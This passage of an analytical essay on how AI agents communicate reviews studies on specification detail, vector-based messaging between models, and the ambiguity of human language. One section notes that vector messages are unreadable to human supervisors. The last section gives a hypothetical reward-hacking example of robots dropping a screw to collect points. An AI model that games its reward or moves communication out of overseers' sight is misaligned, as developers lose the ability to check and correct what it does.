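Developers can also give agents a more exact description at the start. Chacón Sartori (2026) tested this in *The Specification Gap* by gradually removing detail from the instructions for 51 programming tasks. Either one agent wrote all the code, or two agents each wrote half without communicating. One of the pair was told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, which look items up by name, so their halves could easily be incompatible.

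| Instructions | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full description with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full description without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified description | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Removing only the worked examples lowered the pairs' score by 15 points and the single agent's by 11. An example such as "adding this job to an empty list gives this result" shows both agents what the data should look like, even if neither would have thought to ask about it.

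Chacón Sartori describes specifications as a coordination mechanism, but the table supports this only partly. With the fullest instructions, pairs of agents scored about 30 points lower than single agents, and with the barest they scored 31 points lower, so more detail helped both by about the same amount. Part of the gap came from the experiment's design, because the pairs couldn't see the code that set up their shared data, while the single agents could.

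In a follow-up, another agent had to combine two badly matched halves of a program. When it was given the full description, its program passed 88.9% of the tests, about as many as a single agent working from scratch. Adding a report of the conflicts between the halves didn't help. That may be because the combining agent was effectively a single agent with full instructions and some flawed drafts.

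### Sending vectors instead of words

Before a language model chooses each token, it computes a *hidden state*, a list of typically thousands of numbers. Choosing a token discards most of this information, including which other tokens were nearly as likely. In latent communication, a model passes such numbers directly to another model instead of sending text.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Interlat, in which one agent sends another its hidden states instead of words. Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk. The first agent plans to find a mug, wash it in the sink and carry it to the desk. Instead of sending the words of this plan, it sends the hidden states it produced while writing them. A small trained component, called an adapter, converts these into a form the second agent can use. Without the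 adapter, the second agent completed only about 4% of tasks, so models can't automatically use each other's hidden states.

Du and colleagues tested Interlat with small open models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The table shows how often the acting agent succeeded on tasks like those in its training and on new ones.

| What the acting agent had | Qwen 7B, familiar | Qwen 7B, new | Llama 8B, familiar | Llama 8B, new |
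|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| The plan in words, in place of the hidden states | 64.3% | 62.4% | 62.9% | 60.8% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% | 63.6% | 58.4% |
| Training on complete written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% | 69.4% | 70.8% |

The last row is probably a fairer comparison of words and vectors than the second row, where words do much worse, because the agent in the last row had trained on complete written plans. Interlat beat that agent by 1 to 3 points on familiar tasks and by half a point or less on new ones. With a much smaller model, its lead was larger, at 3 points on familiar tasks and 7 on new ones. On a set of mathematics problems, Interlat did slightly worse than training on written reasoning (36.9% against 38.4%), though slightly better on the hardest problems.

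The second agent used the hidden states it received. When Du and colleagues gave it hidden states from a different task, Qwen's success rate on familiar tasks fell to 61.4%, about the same as with no message.

They also reported that shorter messages could be produced up to 24 times faster. Cutting a message to eight vectors reduced the time to produce it from 9.19 seconds to 0.39, but the agent then completed only 57.5% of new tasks, fewer than with no message. Training the sender to compress its messages reduced the time further, to 0.20 seconds, and raised success on new tasks to 60.5%, still no better than with no message. The compressed messages helped only on familiar tasks, of which the agent completed 66.4%.

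### What vectors cost

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 systems in which models exchange vectors instead of text, and finds that their advantages depend on the circumstances. A token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits of information, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. This comparison overstates the advantage of vectors, since a message can contain many tokens and much of a hidden state may be irrelevant to the receiver. Sending vectors also avoids the computation needed to write and read text, but transferring the vectors takes time.

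Suppose skipping the text saves three seconds, and preparing and inserting the vectors takes half a second. The message can reach one gigabyte if it contains a model's working memory of a long conversation. Chips that exchange 50 gigabytes per second move that message in 0.02 seconds, so the system saves about two and a half seconds overall. A network that carries 0.125 gigabytes per second takes eight seconds to move it, so text would be faster.

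Liu recommends vectors mainly for closely connected agents with compatible models, when speed matters and no user needs to see the message. Developers also need the models' internal states, which companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide. And people can't read the messages, so if the acting agent puts the mug in the bin, its developer can't look at the plan to find out which agent made the mistake.

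One possible compromise is to send a short readable message with the vectors. The text might read "I'll move the mug and nothing else," with the details encoded in the vectors. A digital signature can show that nobody altered the vectors on the way, but not that they match the text. Liu notes that even a properly identified sender could transmit something harmful. A supervisor who reads only the text would be trusting a summary they couldn't check.

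### Does human language suit AI agents badly?

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, make a more general case against natural language. They treat speaking as a function from a model's internal states to strings of tokens. Many different states can produce the same string, so the hearer can't recover the speaker's state from it. They argue that the resulting errors accumulate over a conversation until the agents act at cross purposes.

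The first step is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose an agent in a maze writes "the cell to the right is open", and it may or may not have already planned its next six moves. If its partner only needs to know whether the cell is open, the message can leave out whether the agent has planned them without doing harm. A difference between being certain and guessing would matter, but an agent that was guessing could write "I think the cell is open". Zhou and colleagues measure the accumulated loss by how far the hearer's reconstruction is from the speaker's state, not by how often the agents choose the wrong action. In Parikh's story, Bob found the topology book without working out exactly what Ann meant by "blue".

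Errors accumulate only if nobody corrects them, and the pairs of people in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's study corrected theirs as they talked. GPT-5, paired with a copy of itself, solved nearly every maze using ordinary language.

Zhou and colleagues also blame model training, which rewards predicting the next token and doesn't teach models to keep to a role or track a partner's work. This may well explain many failures, but it is a reason to change the training rather than the medium.

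### Is ambiguity unavoidable anyway?

*Impossibility of Unambiguous Communication as a Source of Failure in AI Systems* (Howe and Yampolskiy, 2021) argues that people can't escape ambiguity. One of its examples is "Eliminate the target with a bomb", which could mean using a bomb or eliminating a target who has one. The paper models a conversation as a chain with two states, ambiguous and unambiguous. Each utterance has some chance of changing the state and some chance of leaving it the same, so a conversation that goes on forever is certain to become ambiguous at some point.

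Real conversations are finite, and Howe and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a finite conversation may contain no ambiguity. If each utterance has a 1% chance of making a clear conversation ambiguous, the conversation has a 90% chance of staying clear for ten utterances, but only a 37% chance of staying clear for a hundred.

The same model also allows people to clear up an ambiguity. If each utterance has a 50% chance of doing so, the conversation is ambiguous only

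0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 2%

of the time in the long run. The argument therefore shows that ambiguity will eventually occur, but not that it will be common or that it will affect what anyone does.

Formal notation can be ambiguous too. Howe and Yampolskiy give a small formal grammar that can produce the string "ab" in two ways, so a program could assign it either of two structures. The designer of a notation can usually remove such a defect, which nobody can do for English as a whole. But a notation with only one reading can still leave something out. A valid airport code specifies the destination exactly, but not whether the customer would accept a night flight.

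### Partners nobody planned for

Lipman's theorem about precise languages assumes that people can foresee the situations their words must cover, which someone designing a protocol for agents all over the internet can't do. Sinha and colleagues say that KQML and FIPA-ACL were hard to extend to open and fast-changing settings because they required agents to share predefined meanings.

Whether a precise format is worthwhile depends on how often agents will use it. If a schema takes 20 hours to write and saves two minutes of clarification per job, it takes 600 jobs to recover the time. An airline will soon reach that number, but someone organising a single dinner for forty guests won't. The organiser is also unlikely to find an existing schema with a field for recording that two of the guests aren't on speaking terms.

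Even Fleming and colleagues' system encounters words that its schema doesn't cover, and the agents must then negotiate a shared meaning, which they may add to the schema. They need a flexible medium for that negotiation, and natural language is the obvious one. Xue and colleagues' teams also began with an ordinary written description, which a leading agent turned into a plan before the workers wrote their contracts. If the leading agent misunderstood the description, every worker could fulfill its contract and the team would still build the wrong program.

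### Goals in words

Precise goals can fail in the same way. In reinforcement learning, developers train agents with a reward function, which gives each agent a numerical score for its actions. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of robots that are meant to assemble furniture but learn to collect points by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same screw. If each pick-up earns 1 point and a finished table earns 50, a robot that picks up the screw 100 times scores twice as high as one that builds a table. The scoring is unambiguous, but it doesn't describe what the developer wanted.

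Su and colleagues propose that developers should state such goals in words. In one version, a language model turns a sentence such as "work together efficiently without collisions" into a reward function and revises it based on how the robots behave. In another, language models control the agents and coordinate by talking. The robots in the first version still train on numerical rewards, but the language model writes them and may draw on more information about what people usually mean by "efficiently".

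The best evidence that a more precise medium would do better comes from robots working alone. In the EUREKA system, GPT-4 wrote reward functions for 29 simulated tasks and did better than human experts on 83% of them. Su and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for teams is limited, and they propose experiments instead of reporting any.

They also acknowledge that words bring back the problem of ambiguity. "Agents should cooperate" could mean that they should share resources, keep out of each other's way or actively help each other, and different models might write very different reward functions from the same sentence. Before building anything, developers could at least check for such differences by asking several models to write a reward function from the sentence, training simulated robots on each, and watching what happens when one robot drops its end of a table. If some teams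 stop to help and others carry on moving chairs, the sentence needs a clause about when robots should help each other.
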